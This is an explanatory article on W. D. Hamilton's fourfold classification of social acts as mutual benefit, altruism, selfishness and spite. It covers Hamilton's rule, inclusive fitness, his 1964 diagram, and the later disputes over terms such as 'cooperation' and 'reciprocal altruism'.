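# Hamilton's fourfold classification of social behaviours by fitness effects

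## Fitness, relatedness and the four kinds of social act

Evolutionary biologists use Hamilton's fourfold classification to sort social acts by whether they raise or lower the number of offspring that each of the two organisms involved leaves over its life. The actor is the individual that performs the act, and a recipient is any other individual whose success the act changes. The four classes are now called mutual benefit, altruism, selfishness and spite. *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964), by the British biologist W. D. Hamilton, contains the first version of the scheme.

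Three of the four names are everyday words that mean something different in biology. Understanding their biological meanings requires a little of the theory Hamilton was developing when he drew up the classes.

### Fitness, and why costly help looked like a puzzle

Population geneticists treat natural selection as a change in how common different genes are. Suppose a gene has two versions, and animals with the first leave more surviving young, on average, than animals with the second. Young inherit their parents' genes, so the first version becomes more common with each generation.

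Fitness is the reproductive success that differs between the two kinds of animal. Hamilton held that it should be defined by the number of offspring that reach adulthood, so a clutch of ten eggs eaten by a weasel adds nothing. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) insist in *Social semantics*, a guide to the field's vocabulary, that for social acts the count must also cover the animal's whole lifetime. An animal that loses one brood this year by helping a neighbour, but later raises two extra broods because it helped, has increased its fitness overall.

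Parental care is easy to explain if fitness is measured by the number of adult offspring. A parent that gives food and effort to the young it already has may end up with more grown offspring than one that saves its strength for the next litter. The mathematical theory of the 1950s could not explain why an animal would give food or effort to young that are not its descendants, or risk its safety for them.

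The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* illustrates the difficulty with vervet monkeys. A vervet that spots a predator gives an alarm call, which warns the others but draws attention to the caller. If some monkeys in the group never called, they would run less risk and still hear the others' warnings. Other things being equal, they should leave more young and calling should die out, but vervets still call.

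The usual explanation at the time was that such behaviour exists for the good of the group, which Hamilton doubted. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior* (1963), a short letter, he examined the one model that seemed to support it, by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. Haldane had shown that in a population split into small tribes, where tribes with more altruists grow faster, the number of altruists could rise at first. Hamilton objected that the altruists' share still falls towards zero within every tribe, so their number must eventually do the same. The only exception he could see was if the tribes were periodically reshuffled in a way that happened to bring the altruists back together.

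### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's own answer was to track the gene rather than the animal. A gene G that inclines its carriers to some kind of costly help will spread if the help, on balance, adds to the next generation "a handful of genes containing G in higher concentration" than the population already has, whether or not helping is good for the helper. Help given to relatives can do this because relatives are more likely to carry G themselves.

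The size of the increase depends on relatedness, written r. It is one half between full siblings and between parent and offspring, one quarter between half-siblings, and one eighth between first cousins. A full sister is therefore as likely as a daughter to carry a copy of G by descent.

These fractions invite an objection: surely full siblings have far more than half their genes in common? They do. Gardner (2015), in *Hamilton's Rule*, points out that people share 99% of their genes with chimpanzees. Relatedness measures similarity over and above the population average, and some arithmetic shows why that is the right thing to measure. Say G accounts for 10% of the gene copies at its place in the population, and the actor carries G in both of its own copies. A random stranger will carry G at the average rate, 10%. A full sibling will stand, on average, halfway between the population and the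 actor, at 55%, and a first cousin an eighth of the way, at about 21%. If the actor helps strangers to breed, the extra young carry G at the rate the population already has, and G becomes no commoner. If it helps a sibling, G gains. (Someone less similar to the actor than the average stranger has a negative relatedness, which becomes important for spite.)

The condition for a helping gene to spread now fits on one line. Let c be the number of surviving offspring the act costs the actor, and b the number it adds for the recipient. Selection favours the act when

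rb > c.

Hamilton's rule multiplies the recipient's benefit by its relatedness to the actor and compares the result with the actor's cost. If an act costs the actor 1 offspring and gives a full sibling 3, the discounted benefit is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost by 0.5, so selection favours the act. If the recipient is a first cousin, the discounted benefit is only 3/8, which is less than the cost. The cousin would have to gain more than 8 offspring for selection to favour the act. Hamilton wrote in 1964 that in his model world nobody would give up their life for any single person, but everybody would do so to save more than "two brothers, or four half-brothers, or eight first cousins".

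The letter of 1963 already contains the rule, in the form k > 1/r, where k is the recipient's gain divided by the actor's loss. Gardner explains why the letter appeared before the long mathematical paper, which Hamilton had written earlier. A reviewer, later identified as John Maynard Smith, wanted the paper split in two. During the delay, Hamilton wrote a short account of the main results and sent it to *Nature*, which rejected it at once and suggested a psychological or sociological journal. *The American Naturalist* accepted it as a letter to the editor. The biologist E. L. Charnov named the rule "Hamilton's rule" in 1977.

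These quantities, especially b and c, are hard to measure in the wild, but field biologists have done it. In one of the more thorough attempts, *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) studied these small birds in a valley in Sheffield, with records going back to 1994. Pairs that lose their nest late in the season often stop breeding for the year, and some of these birds feed the chicks at another pair's nest. Each helper adds about 0.29 to the number of male chicks that survive to join the breeding population the next year. Many helpers are unrelated to the birds they help, so their average relatedness to the chicks is only 0.16, compared with about 0.5 for their own chicks. Helping also lowers the helper's chance of surviving, but Hatchwell and colleagues found that the benefits, weighted by relatedness, outweighed the costs.

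### Direct, indirect and inclusive fitness

Hamilton's rule adds an act's effects on the actor's direct and indirect fitness. Direct fitness is the part of an individual's genetic success that comes from producing its own offspring. Indirect fitness is the part that comes from its effects on the reproduction of others who share its genes, with each effect multiplied by relatedness. Together they make up inclusive fitness. In the example of the sibling who gains 3, the act changes the actor's direct fitness by −1, its indirect fitness by +1.5 and its inclusive fitness by +0.5.

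An individual's inclusive fitness includes its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness, not all the offspring those relatives produce. If a bird's sister raises four chicks without any help, those chicks add nothing to the bird's indirect fitness, however closely related they are. Only chicks that would not have survived without the bird's help count. Hamilton also removed the effects of neighbours' help or harm from the count of an individual's own offspring, and then added the individual's effects on those neighbours, weighted by relatedness. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, considers it key to the whole approach that every change in reproduction is assigned to the individual whose behaviour caused it.

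### The four cells

The modern table uses only direct fitness. West and colleagues classify each act by the sign of its effect on the actor and the recipient, listing the actor's sign first.

| | Recipient's direct fitness rises | Recipient's direct fitness falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor's direct fitness rises** | Mutual benefit (+/+) | Selfishness (+/−) |
| **Actor's direct fitness falls** | Altruism (−/+) | Spite (−/−) |

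("Cooperation" is not a fifth cell. Biologists use it for acts in the left-hand column that selection favours at least partly because they help the recipient.)

In *War and peace*, Leggett, Brown and Reece (2014) give animal examples of all four kinds of social act. In some paper wasps, low-ranking females help an unrelated dominant female raise her young. The dominant gets a bigger brood and the helper gets a reasonable chance of inheriting the nest, so the help is mutually beneficial. A male lion that takes over a pride kills the cubs his predecessor fathered, which brings their mothers into season sooner. The killing is selfish because he gains offspring while the cubs lose any chance of reproducing. The standard example of altruism is the sterile workers of ants, bees and termites, which forage, guard the nest and tend the queen's brood but leave no young of their own.

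The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* provides an example of spite, which lowers the fitness of both actor and recipient. The wasp develops as a mass of embryos inside the body of another insect, and some of these become soldiers that never reach sexual maturity and so have no offspring. The soldiers prefer to kill embryos that are not their kin, which frees up food for their brothers and sisters.

These are the clear cases, but Leggett and colleagues warn that the costs and benefits of many social behaviours are extremely difficult to quantify, and that biologists do not yet fully understand many of the examples in Leggett and colleagues' table. Researchers also disagree somewhat about where the boundaries between categories lie. Foster (2008), in *Altruism*, allows an act to count as altruism or spite even when it costs the actor nothing. Bourke (2014), in *Hamilton's rule and the causes of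 social evolution*, uses "altruism" for a net loss of direct fitness. He did not count as an altruist a bug that lays its eggs among a relative's, which benefits the relative's brood at no net cost or gain to the bug itself.

The table classifies acts by their effects, so relatedness does not appear in it. Newcomers get this point wrong most often, because relatedness is so prominent in the rule. The earlier act that costs 1 and gives 3 is altruism whether the recipient is a sibling, a cousin or a stranger, because in each case the actor loses offspring and the recipient gains them. Whether selection favours the act depends on r, so relatedness helps explain how the act could have evolved.

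Bourke's survey of field studies shows that a behaviour can be altruistic in Hamilton's sense even when Hamilton's rule does not explain it. He collected 12 studies that had estimated r, b and c in natural populations. In 10 of them the behaviour reduced the actors' direct fitness, so he classed it as altruism. The rule held in five of those ten, and in three more it held only in some years or for some group sizes. In another, the behaviour was neither favoured nor disfavoured. In the last, on a species of sweat bee, the workers' help to their relatives did not make up for the offspring they gave up by not nesting alone. The original researchers suspected that the queens manipulated the workers into helping.

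The classification scores the actor by direct fitness, even though selection tends to increase inclusive fitness. In this theory, any act that selection favours has a positive effect on the actor's inclusive fitness, so scoring by inclusive fitness would give every such act a plus for the actor, and none could count as altruism or spite. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers defined altruism by its apparent cost to inclusive fitness. West and colleagues reply that selection could not favour altruism of that kind unless one looked only at the short term and ignored some later gain. Scoring by direct fitness distinguishes the sterile worker, whose genes spread entirely through her relatives, from the wasp that is waiting to inherit the nest.

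### Causes, mechanisms and motives

Hamilton's classification concerns why a behaviour evolved, which is a separate question from how an animal comes to produce it. A standard illustration of the difference comes from Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour. Black-headed gulls carry broken eggshells away from their nests. One explanation is that they tend to remove objects that are white or egg-coloured, frilly at the edges and very light. Another is that removing the shells makes predators flying overhead less likely to find the brood. Both explanations are correct, and neither can replace the other. West and colleagues, who retell the example, call the first proximate and the second ultimate.

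Long-tailed tits show the same division between mechanism and evolutionary explanation in a social act. The mechanism is that young tits learn vocal cues that identify their kin, and as adults they prefer to help birds they recognise by those cues. The benefit to relatives explains why selection would keep this mechanism. The tits never estimate r, and some species help relatives without recognising them at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an animal that simply helps whoever is nearby will mostly help relatives if relatives tend to live close together. Hamilton summed up his principle in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964) by writing that the individual "will seem to value" its neighbours' fitness according to their relatedness, and "seem" is accurate because the animal doesn't need to calculate relatedness to behave this way.

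Motives are part of the mechanism behind an act. In everyday speech an act is altruistic only if the person meant to help, but altruism in Hamilton's sense requires neither intention nor a mind. Foster's examples include the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, in which thousands of single cells gather into a tower and many of them, the altruists, die to form the stalk that holds the others up. Even when a motive is real, the evolutionary question can remain open. Brain-imaging experiments suggest that people get satisfaction from punishing those who fail to cooperate, but West and colleagues observe that this explains how the behaviour is produced and leaves open why brains evolved to find punishment satisfying.

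The same goes for spite, an even more emotive word in everyday use. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* separates psychological spite from evolutionary spite, and describes examples of the evolutionary kind as extraordinarily rare, partly because it is hard to rule out that the actor will profit later. A *Copidosoma* soldier can be spiteful in the evolutionary sense, though it presumably feels no ill will towards its victims. A person who ruins a rival out of pure malice, at some expense, is acting selfishly in the evolutionary sense if removing the rival leaves that person with more surviving children.

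## Hamilton's 1964 diagram and what selection does in each cell

Hamilton's fourfold table appears near the end of the first 1964 paper, in a short section on how far selection can push altruism and selfishness. He had just built a mathematical model of selection among relatives. He drew the diagram as a step in a calculation, to separate the acts for which the outcome of selection was obvious from those he still had to work out, and he named only the second group.

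### The symbols and the diagram

Each individual in the model starts with one basic unit of reproduction, and behaviour adds to it or subtracts from it. If everybody had exactly one unit, the population would stay the same size and would not evolve. Hamilton wrote δa for the change that an individual's genes make to its own fitness, and δT° for the total change they make to the fitness of its neighbours, meaning everyone else the individual affects. The small circle shows that the total leaves out the individual itself. If a bird's behaviour lowers its own fitness by 0.1 of a unit and raises one sister's by 0.2 and another sister's by 0.1, then δa = −0.1 and δT° = +0.3.

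These numbers are averages over everyone with the same genes. If a gene inclines its carriers to feed their siblings, but a fifth of the carriers have no siblings, the average includes the fifth who never feed anyone. A bird that helps and dies as a result has the same δa as a bird that helps and comes to no harm.

The ratio between the two effects is k:

δT° = k·δa.

In the example k is −3, because the sisters gain three units for every unit the bird loses. A negative k always means that one side gains and the other loses. If k is positive, the individual and its neighbours gain together or lose together. Hamilton's diagram, redrawn, looks like this:

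| | Neighbours gain (δT° positive) | Neighbours lose (δT° negative) |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual gains (δa positive)** | k positive: selected | k negative: selfish behaviour, ? |
| **Individual loses (δa negative)** | k negative: altruistic behaviour, ? | k positive: counter-selected |

### The inclusive fitness effect

Hamilton needed to know whether selection makes a gene more or less common when it affects several kinds of relative at once, so that he could replace the question marks. He split every effect on a relative into two parts. If an animal helps its half-sibling to raise four more young, a quarter of that extra reproduction goes to copies of genes that the two animals inherited from their shared parent. The other three quarters goes to unrelated genes. Like help given to strangers, it makes the gene pool bigger without changing the proportions in it. Hamilton called this the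 diluting effect. It can slow a gene's spread, but it cannot turn a spreading gene into a declining one, so he could ignore it when he only wanted the direction of change.

That leaves the effect on the individual itself and the part of the effect on neighbours that goes to shared genes. Let r° be the average relatedness of the neighbours, counting each neighbour in proportion to how much its fitness changes. The part that goes to shared genes is then r°·δT°, and the inclusive fitness effect is

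δa + r°·δT° = δa + r°·k·δa = δa(k·r° + 1).

Selection favours the behaviour when this is positive and opposes it when this is negative.

Two of the cells need no further work. If an act helps all the neighbours it affects, or harms all of them, r° lies between 0 and 1. With a positive k the bracket is then always positive, and the whole expression has the same sign as δa. An act that is good for everyone spreads, and an act that is bad for everyone disappears. (Hamilton reopened the lose-lose cell in 1970, using a measure of relatedness that can fall below zero.)

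With a negative k the bracket can have either sign. An altruist has a negative δa, so the bracket must also be negative for the product to be positive. This requires k·r° to be below −1, or

−k > 1/r°.

A selfish individual has a positive δa, so the bracket must be positive as well:

−k < 1/r°.

The same number, 1/r°, is therefore a minimum for altruism and a maximum for selfishness.

| Relative affected | r° | Altruism spreads if, for each unit the actor loses, the relative gains | Selfishness spreads if, for each unit the actor gains, the relative loses |
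|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 1/2 | more than 2 | less than 2 |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | more than 4 | less than 4 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | more than 8 | less than 8 |

An example from the selfish column is a nestling that steals food that would have given its full sibling 1 unit of fitness. If the thief gets 0.6 of a unit from the food, −k is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. That is below 2, and the inclusive fitness effect is 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, so stealing spreads. If the thief spills so much that it gets only 0.4, −k is 2.5, the effect is −0.1, and selection opposes the theft. Hamilton concluded that siblings should rob each other whenever the robber can use at least half of what it takes, although at exactly half the effect is zero. The familiar form of the rule, rb > c, gives the same answers if b and c can be negative.

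Relatedness only weakly restrains selfishness when the victims are distant relatives. An individual that robs its cousins can waste more than four fifths of what it takes and still increase its inclusive fitness. Hamilton accepted that, from a gene's point of view, it is worth depriving many distant relatives to gain a small advantage.

### Fitness as a substance

Hamilton found the cells with a negative k more interesting because their outcome was less obvious, and he thought that most acts would fall into them. Survival and reproduction depend partly on material things, such as food, and two animals cannot eat the same worm. To that extent, fitness can pass from one individual to another, but its total tends to stay the same.

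If the total stays the same, k is −1. An altruistic act that takes one unit from the actor and gives one to a neighbour never passes the test, because 1/r° is never less than 1. Between clones, for which r° is 1, it only breaks even. A selfish transfer of the same kind always spreads unless the victim is a clone. Relatedness slows its spread to a fraction 1 − r° of the normal speed, or half among full siblings. Hamilton saw ordinary competition as an attempt to transfer the means of survival and reproduction from competitors to oneself.

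So altruism needs an act that breaks the conservation of fitness by giving the recipient more than the actor loses. When k is negative, its size measures how far the act departs from conservation. Hamilton called this size the ratio of gain for an altruistic act and the ratio of diminution for a selfish one. If a thief destroys as much as it uses, its victims lose two units for each unit it gains, and the ratio of diminution is 2.

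### The alarm call

Hamilton's example of a high ratio of gain was a bird's alarm call. Like the vervet's call, it probably puts the caller at slightly more risk, but it makes a nearby bird much safer if that bird had not noticed the danger. The caller's δa is therefore slightly negative and δT° is positive and much larger, which puts the call in the altruistic cell with −k above 1. The argument about worms does not apply because a warning is information, which the caller still has after sharing it.

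Hamilton gave no figures, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose a call raises the caller's risk of death by 1 in 1,000 and lowers a neighbour's by 1 in 100, and that both would otherwise have the same expected number of future offspring. Then −k is 10, and calling spreads if the average relatedness is above one tenth, as it is between first cousins (one eighth).

The call can save roughly one bird's life, however many birds hear it. Hamilton pointed out in a footnote that a flock of 200 birds doesn't multiply the benefit by 200, because the predator would hardly surprise more than one bird anyway.

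In the second 1964 paper Hamilton compared warning calls with the bad taste of some insects. A predator must bite one insect before it learns to leave that insect's relatives alone, so the cost to the "altruist" is high relative to the gain. A warning call is much less risky, and he thought it could plausibly pass the test even without counting parents that warn their own young. Studies of ringed birds suggested that adults in neighbouring territories were often more closely related than one would expect of animals that can fly. He also explained the thumping of rabbits by the average relatedness in a warren. Grooming was even easier to explain, because it takes a little effort and removes parasites from places the other animal cannot reach.

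These applications of the inequality are plausible, but they do not test it. Nobody had measured how much a call harms the caller or helps the hearer, and Hamilton wrote that it was "reasonable to guess" at the size of k. His biographer Segerstrale (2015) reports in *Science as Adventure* that both the journal's referee and Hamilton's PhD advisers wanted to know that the theory worked in practice.

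The philosopher Jonathan Birch also raises a theoretical difficulty with the example in *Hamilton's Two Conceptions of Social Fitness* (2016). A bird that calls gives away its own position, which may leave it less able to benefit when others call. The value of a warning then depends partly on whether the hearer has called too. Inclusive fitness credits each effect to the one individual that caused it, and Birch shows that this can give the wrong answer in such a case. Hamilton's alternative method, which adds up the help and harm each individual receives, can still give the right one.

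### From the 1963 letter to the modern table

The 1963 letter contains much less than the diagram. Hamilton considered only one altruist and one relative, and the k in his rule was a plain positive number. There was no threshold for selfishness and no table. The minus sign appeared in 1964 because k now had to cover acts of all four kinds. (In the second 1964 paper, where he was discussing warnings and other altruistic acts, he went back to the positive k.)

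Parts of the altruism threshold predate the letter. The geneticist R. A. Fisher had observed in 1930 that when a bad-tasting larva's death protects its siblings, protecting a sibling counts half as much as protecting the larva itself would. Haldane came closer in 1955, in a passage that Birch reprints in *The Philosophy of Social Evolution*. He imagined a rare gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, with one chance in ten of drowning. In Hamilton's terms, −k is 10 if a child's life counts the same as an adult's. That is well above the thresholds of 2 for the rescuer's own child or sibling and 4 for a nephew, just above the 8 for a first cousin, and below the 16 for a first cousin's child. Haldane reached the same conclusions in words: a clear gain for the child, sibling or nephew, a very slight one for the cousin, and a probable loss for the cousin's child.

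Haldane doubted that such genes could become established except in small populations, where most of the children at risk would be fairly close relatives. As Birch explains, Hamilton showed that the process also works in large populations and with common genes, as long as individuals interact with relatives more than with others.

The two unnamed cells got their names later. According to West and colleagues, "spite" came from Hamilton's 1970 paper, and they proposed "mutual benefit" themselves in 2007. Writers often attribute the full set of names to the 1964 paper. Segerstrale describes it as covering selfishness, altruism, cooperation and spite, and Birch's doctoral thesis, *Kin Selection*, credits it with a scheme of mutually beneficial, selfish, altruistic and spiteful behaviour. The diagram does include all four combinations of gain and loss. But Hamilton concluded in 1964 that selection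 would remove any behaviour in the lose-lose cell, so he could not yet explain how spite could evolve.

The modern table also omits whether selection would favour the behaviour in each cell. West and colleagues present it as a classification of behaviours that selection has favoured, whereas Hamilton's diagram includes acts that no animal would be expected to keep performing, since one of its purposes was to identify them.

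The columns also changed, though less visibly. Hamilton's columns give the total effect on all neighbours, while the modern table's give the effect on a single recipient. The difference matters when an act helps some neighbours and harms others. Suppose an animal loses 1 unit of fitness by an act that gives its full sibling 4 units and takes 5 from unrelated neighbours. The neighbours, including the sibling, lose 1 unit overall, so the act belongs in the cell marked "counter-selected". Yet its inclusive fitness effect is −1 + (0.5 × 4) − (0 × 5) = +1, so selection favours it. The formula still works, but r° is −2, which is not an average of anyone's relatedness. In the modern table, the same act is altruism towards the sibling and spite towards the others.

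*Kin Selection* suggests averaging the effects when there are several recipients. The average always has the same sign as Hamilton's total, so it has the same problem. The thesis also adds a row and a column for effects of zero, making nine cells. Hamilton's k is undefined for an act that has no effect on the actor's fitness, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. The inclusive fitness effect of such an act is r°·δT°, so any help to a relative passes the test.

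### The limits Hamilton stated

The organisms in the model mate at random, breed once at the end of a fixed period and are then replaced by the next generation. Hamilton admitted he had no general proof for other life cycles, but thought it would not be "too foolhardy" to extend the principle to them. He was more worried about three other assumptions.

Hamilton's analysis assumes that selection is slow. The relatedness fractions 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 are exact for genes that selection does not affect, and good approximations for genes whose frequency changes slowly. Hamilton tried to calculate the error for faster change but reported that he could not find a general answer. The fractions also fail for a new mutation. Siblings may carry it, depending on when it arose in the parent, but other relatives will not have it until some generations have passed. This gives genes for taking a slight advantage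 over genes for giving, though Hamilton expected a mutation for giving to overcome it. Frank recounts that Hamilton replaced this measure of relatedness with a better one in 1970.

The model also assumes that effects add up, so an act changes the recipient's fitness by the same amount whatever genes the recipient has and however well it is already doing. Hamilton thought this reasonable for gifts, since an animal can give away as much of its property as its instincts incline it to. The assumption fits taking much less well, though it might hold for some kinds of stealthy theft. More often, two animals contest a resource and divide it according to their strength, so the result depends on both of them. Hamilton calculated that the error is small if the competitors are nearly equal.

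Large selfish effects cause the most trouble for Hamilton's model. If every neighbour takes a fixed amount from an individual, the losses can add up to more than it had, leaving it with less than zero offspring. A very selfish gene can spread at first, but as it becomes common, its carriers increasingly take from each other, and in the model the population heads for collapse. Hamilton concluded that the effects of such a gene must weaken as it spreads, which his equations did not allow for. His example was the "killer" trait of the single-celled *Paramecium*, which he said would need a separate model.

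Hamilton proved that average inclusive fitness in his model always rises if individuals only give benefits to their neighbours. If they can do harm, selection still favours higher inclusive fitness, but it may overshoot and leave the average lower. The threshold for selfishness has the same simple form as the one for altruism, but it is reliable only when the effects are small.

Later defenders of the theory have mostly accepted this restriction. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, argues that the assumptions behind inclusive fitness are unlikely to hold exactly in any real population, but hold approximately under a particular kind of weak selection. Hamilton believed, for separate reasons, that this kind of selection built complex adaptations.

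Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, make the same assumption and write the inclusive fitness effect as −c + br, which is Hamilton's expression in modern notation. They apply it to young animals that may leave the group where they were born. Leaving is risky, but it frees a place that the leaver's relatives can compete for. Suppose a fifth of those that leave die on the way. If a fifth of all young already leave, then by their formula selection favours a slightly stronger tendency to leave when relatedness to the others born in the group is above 0.24. If half already leave, relatedness must be above 0.36, because those that stay face less competition from their own group and more of the benefit goes to unrelated newcomers. The value of k therefore depends on how the rest of the population behaves, so the same act can spread in one population and die out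 in another.

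## How the scoring rules fixed the word cooperation

By 1970 Hamilton had named three of his four cells. Over the following decades biologists called the fourth, in which both sides gain, "cooperation", "mutualism" or "helping", but each of those words also had another use. "Altruism" had one meaning in Hamilton's papers and later gained several more. West and colleagues wrote their 2007 review to clear this up. They thought theorists largely agreed about how selection works on social behaviour, and that some of the remaining disputes came from people using one word for different things, especially in research across fields, such as the study of human cooperation.

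Their review can be read as a set of rules for scoring an act and then naming the result.

### What the scorer counts

In this classification, an act is social only if it affects the fitness of both the actor and somebody else. *Kin Selection* points out that a meerkat's alarm call is therefore social in the wild, but not when the meerkat calls alone in a laboratory. The scorer works out whether the act raises or lowers each party's direct fitness, measured in absolute terms over a whole lifetime.

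The lifetime rule can move an act from one cell to another. Suppose a young bird spends a year feeding a breeding pair's chicks instead of nesting. It gives up 1 offspring of its own, and the pair raise 2 more than they would have raised alone. A biologist who stopped watching at the end of the season would call this altruism. But if helping also raises the bird's chance of inheriting the territory from 20% to 50%, and the territory is worth 5 offspring, the 30-point increase is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 offspring. The helper then gains 0.5 offspring over its life, and the act is mutual benefit. If the territory is worth only 3 offspring, the later gain is 0.9, the lifetime effect is −0.1, and the act is altruism.

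The two cases look the same in the first season but need different explanations. When the territory is worth 5, selection would favour helping even if the bird and the pair were unrelated. When it is worth 3, the helper's genes can gain only through the pair's extra chicks, and by Hamilton's rule its relatedness to those chicks must be above 0.05 to make up for the shortfall of 0.1. West and colleagues wanted the word "altruism" to mark this difference between direct and indirect benefits. They didn't think the distinction made mutual benefit less interesting, since a delayed benefit to the actor can be harder to demonstrate than a benefit to its kin.

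The absolute rule settles the comparison. If an act gives the actor 1 extra offspring and each of its neighbours 3, the actor falls behind its neighbours, but it still has 1 more offspring than it would have had otherwise, so it scores a plus. The reason is that a gene's spread depends on how its carriers do in the whole breeding population, of which the neighbours are only a part. (The biologist D. S. Wilson and others compared the actor with its group mates instead, and called some acts of this kind "weakly altruistic".)

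### Naming the acts that help

Several textbooks used "cooperation", the obvious word, for the +/+ cell. But field biologists already used "cooperative breeding" for systems in which some adults help to raise young that are not their own, and they were still trying to find out how much the helpers gained directly and how much they gained through relatives. If "cooperation" or "helping" means +/+, using either word for this behaviour assumes that the helpers gain directly before anyone has shown that they do.

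The word "mutualism" had two meanings. Ecologists use it for a relationship between species, such as the one between flowers and the insects that pollinate them. Such a relationship involves at least two behaviours, one on each side, but the word was also used for the +/+ cell, which describes the effect of a single act on two parties. It is easy to see why an act that benefits its performer would evolve, but much harder to see why a plant should go on making nectar when an insect might take it without pollinating anything. The reviewers had added to the confusion themselves, since the papers they cited for each meaning included some of their own.

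They chose "mutual benefit" for the +/+ cell and left "mutualism" to ecologists. They admitted that new definitions usually do more harm than good, but argued that this one was justified because every existing term already had another meaning. John Maynard Smith had used the phrase in much the same sense in 1982. Not everyone adopted it, and a year later Foster labelled the +/+ cell of his own diagram "mutualism".

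That left "cooperation" free for a wider class of acts. West and colleagues used it for any act that benefits a recipient and that selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. They added the second condition because they thought the first alone included too much. When an elephant produces dung, it gets rid of its waste and a dung beetle gets a meal. Both gain, so the act is mutual benefit, but it seems perverse to say that the elephant is cooperating with the beetle.

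Their second test case illustrates the condition. Two species of bacteria, A and B, each feed on the other's waste. Both would excrete it anyway, so the excretion is mutually beneficial but isn't cooperation. Now suppose that some A cells excrete more waste than they need to. The B cells around them grow better and produce more waste, which feeds those same A cells. If those A cells gain more from the extra food than they lose by producing the extra waste, they leave more descendants, and A's output rises over the generations. The signs are still +/+, but the excretion is now cooperation because its effect on B is part of why A excretes so much.

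The word "partly" is needed because A's cells also gain, and the benefit to B counts only because it comes back to A's cells. Every altruistic act that selection favours also passes the test, because it lowers the actor's direct fitness and so, in Hamilton's theory, can have spread only through the help it gave to relatives. Cooperation therefore includes all of the altruism category and some of the mutual benefit category.

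West and colleagues defended the condition by pointing to a similar one that had proved useful in the study of animal communication. Maynard Smith and David Harper had defined a signal as something that changes another organism's behaviour, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response has also evolved. A cue is any feature of the world that an animal can use to guide its behaviour. A male frog's mating call is a signal to female frogs, but it is a cue to the bats that use it to find frogs, because the call didn't evolve to attract bats. Similarly, the elephant's dung benefits the beetle, but elephants didn't evolve to produce dung because it helps beetles. The analogy is imperfect because a signal, unlike cooperation, requires an evolved response in the receiver.

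### Reciprocal altruism

Under the lifetime rule, the best-known misnomer is "reciprocal altruism". Robert Trivers introduced the term in 1971 for unrelated individuals that take turns helping each other, for example by preferring partners that have helped them before. Suppose that giving help reduces an animal's offspring by 1 and receiving help adds 3. An animal that gives help, and later receives help because it gave, ends up with 2 more offspring, and so does its partner. Each act of giving therefore counts as mutual benefit rather than altruism.

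The sum counts only the help an animal receives "because it gave". If the partner would have helped anyway, the giver has lost 1. When the return is uncertain, giving is mutual benefit with these numbers as long as it raises the chance of being helped by more than one third. If it raises the chance by only a fifth, the expected return is 0.6, the giver loses 0.4 on average, and the act is altruism in Hamilton's sense. Selection would then remove it among unrelated animals.

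Hamilton thought reciprocal altruism was misnamed, and in 1981 he and the political scientist Robert Axelrod called it "reciprocal cooperation" instead. West and colleagues preferred that term or "reciprocity", but expected the old name to survive because it had been in use for so long. They suspected that it had caused confusion, since many people took kin selection and reciprocal altruism to be the two leading explanations of altruism. Reciprocal altruism is only one of many ways in which helping can benefit the helper, so it doesn't explain altruism. In a 1985 book, Trivers adopted Hamilton's scoring, under which reciprocal help isn't altruism, but in other passages he still described two individuals as trading altruistic acts.

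Requejo-Martínez (2013), in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, argues that the two sides in this quarrel shared a concept and differed only over the time frame. Reciprocal help is altruistic in the short term, when the giver cannot predict what the partner will do next, and mutually beneficial over a lifetime. He advises writers to state the time frame whenever they use the word. That seems a fair account of how the quarrel arose, but the lifetime time frame is more informative about evolution. A gene for giving help spreads or disappears according to its carriers' total gains and losses, and the score after one exchange leaves out the return that keeps the behaviour going.

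West and colleagues drew up a table of the signs for six terms to show how far the vocabulary had drifted. Altruism has a minus for the actor and a plus for the recipient. Mutual benefit and reciprocal altruism share a cell because both have two pluses. Cooperation and weak altruism have a plus for the recipient and either sign for the actor. Strong reciprocity, a term from research on people, means a readiness to reward those who cooperate and punish those who break the rules. It can have either sign in either position, since punishment may well harm the recipient. Three of the six terms contain the word "altruism", and theorists have also called strong reciprocity altruistic, but only plain altruism always falls in Hamilton's altruism cell.

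West and colleagues also objected to calling punishment "altruistic" without working out who benefits. Punishment may benefit the punisher by making the punisher's group more cooperative. It may make the culprit more helpful to the punisher's relatives, in which case the term could be right. Or it may weaken the relatives' competitors at a cost to the punisher, which would make it spite.

### Rival definitions

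Biologists disagree even about the traditional meaning of "cooperation". *Kin Selection* defines it as any social behaviour that benefits a recipient, whatever its effect on the actor, and cites Trivers's 1985 book and a 1995 book on ants by Bourke and Nigel Franks. West and colleagues cite the same two books for a narrower meaning, which covers only behaviour that benefits both actor and recipient (+/+).

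*Kin Selection* suggests that a technical definition of cooperation should cover roughly what people would recognise as working together or helping one another. It should include leafcutter ants, which carry leaves home to feed the fungus they eat, and the slime mould cells that build a tower, but exclude a shark eating a seal. The three definitions classify these cases as follows.

| Case | Any benefit to a recipient | +/+ only | Benefit, and selected partly for it |
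|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant dung feeds a beetle | Cooperation | Cooperation | No |
| Two bacteria live on each other's unavoidable waste | Cooperation | Cooperation | No |
| One of them has evolved a higher output because it benefits the other | Cooperation | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| A sterile ant feeds the queen's brood | Cooperation | No | Cooperation |
| An animal helps strangers at a lifetime cost, and selection is removing the habit | Cooperation | No | No |

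The +/+ definition does worst, because it counts the elephant as a cooperator and leaves out the ant. The broadest definition correctly includes the ant, but it also counts the elephant's dung as cooperation. The definition in the last column classifies both correctly but excludes an animal that really is helping. Requejo-Martínez objects to definitions based on selection because they fail in this way when selection is working against the behaviour.

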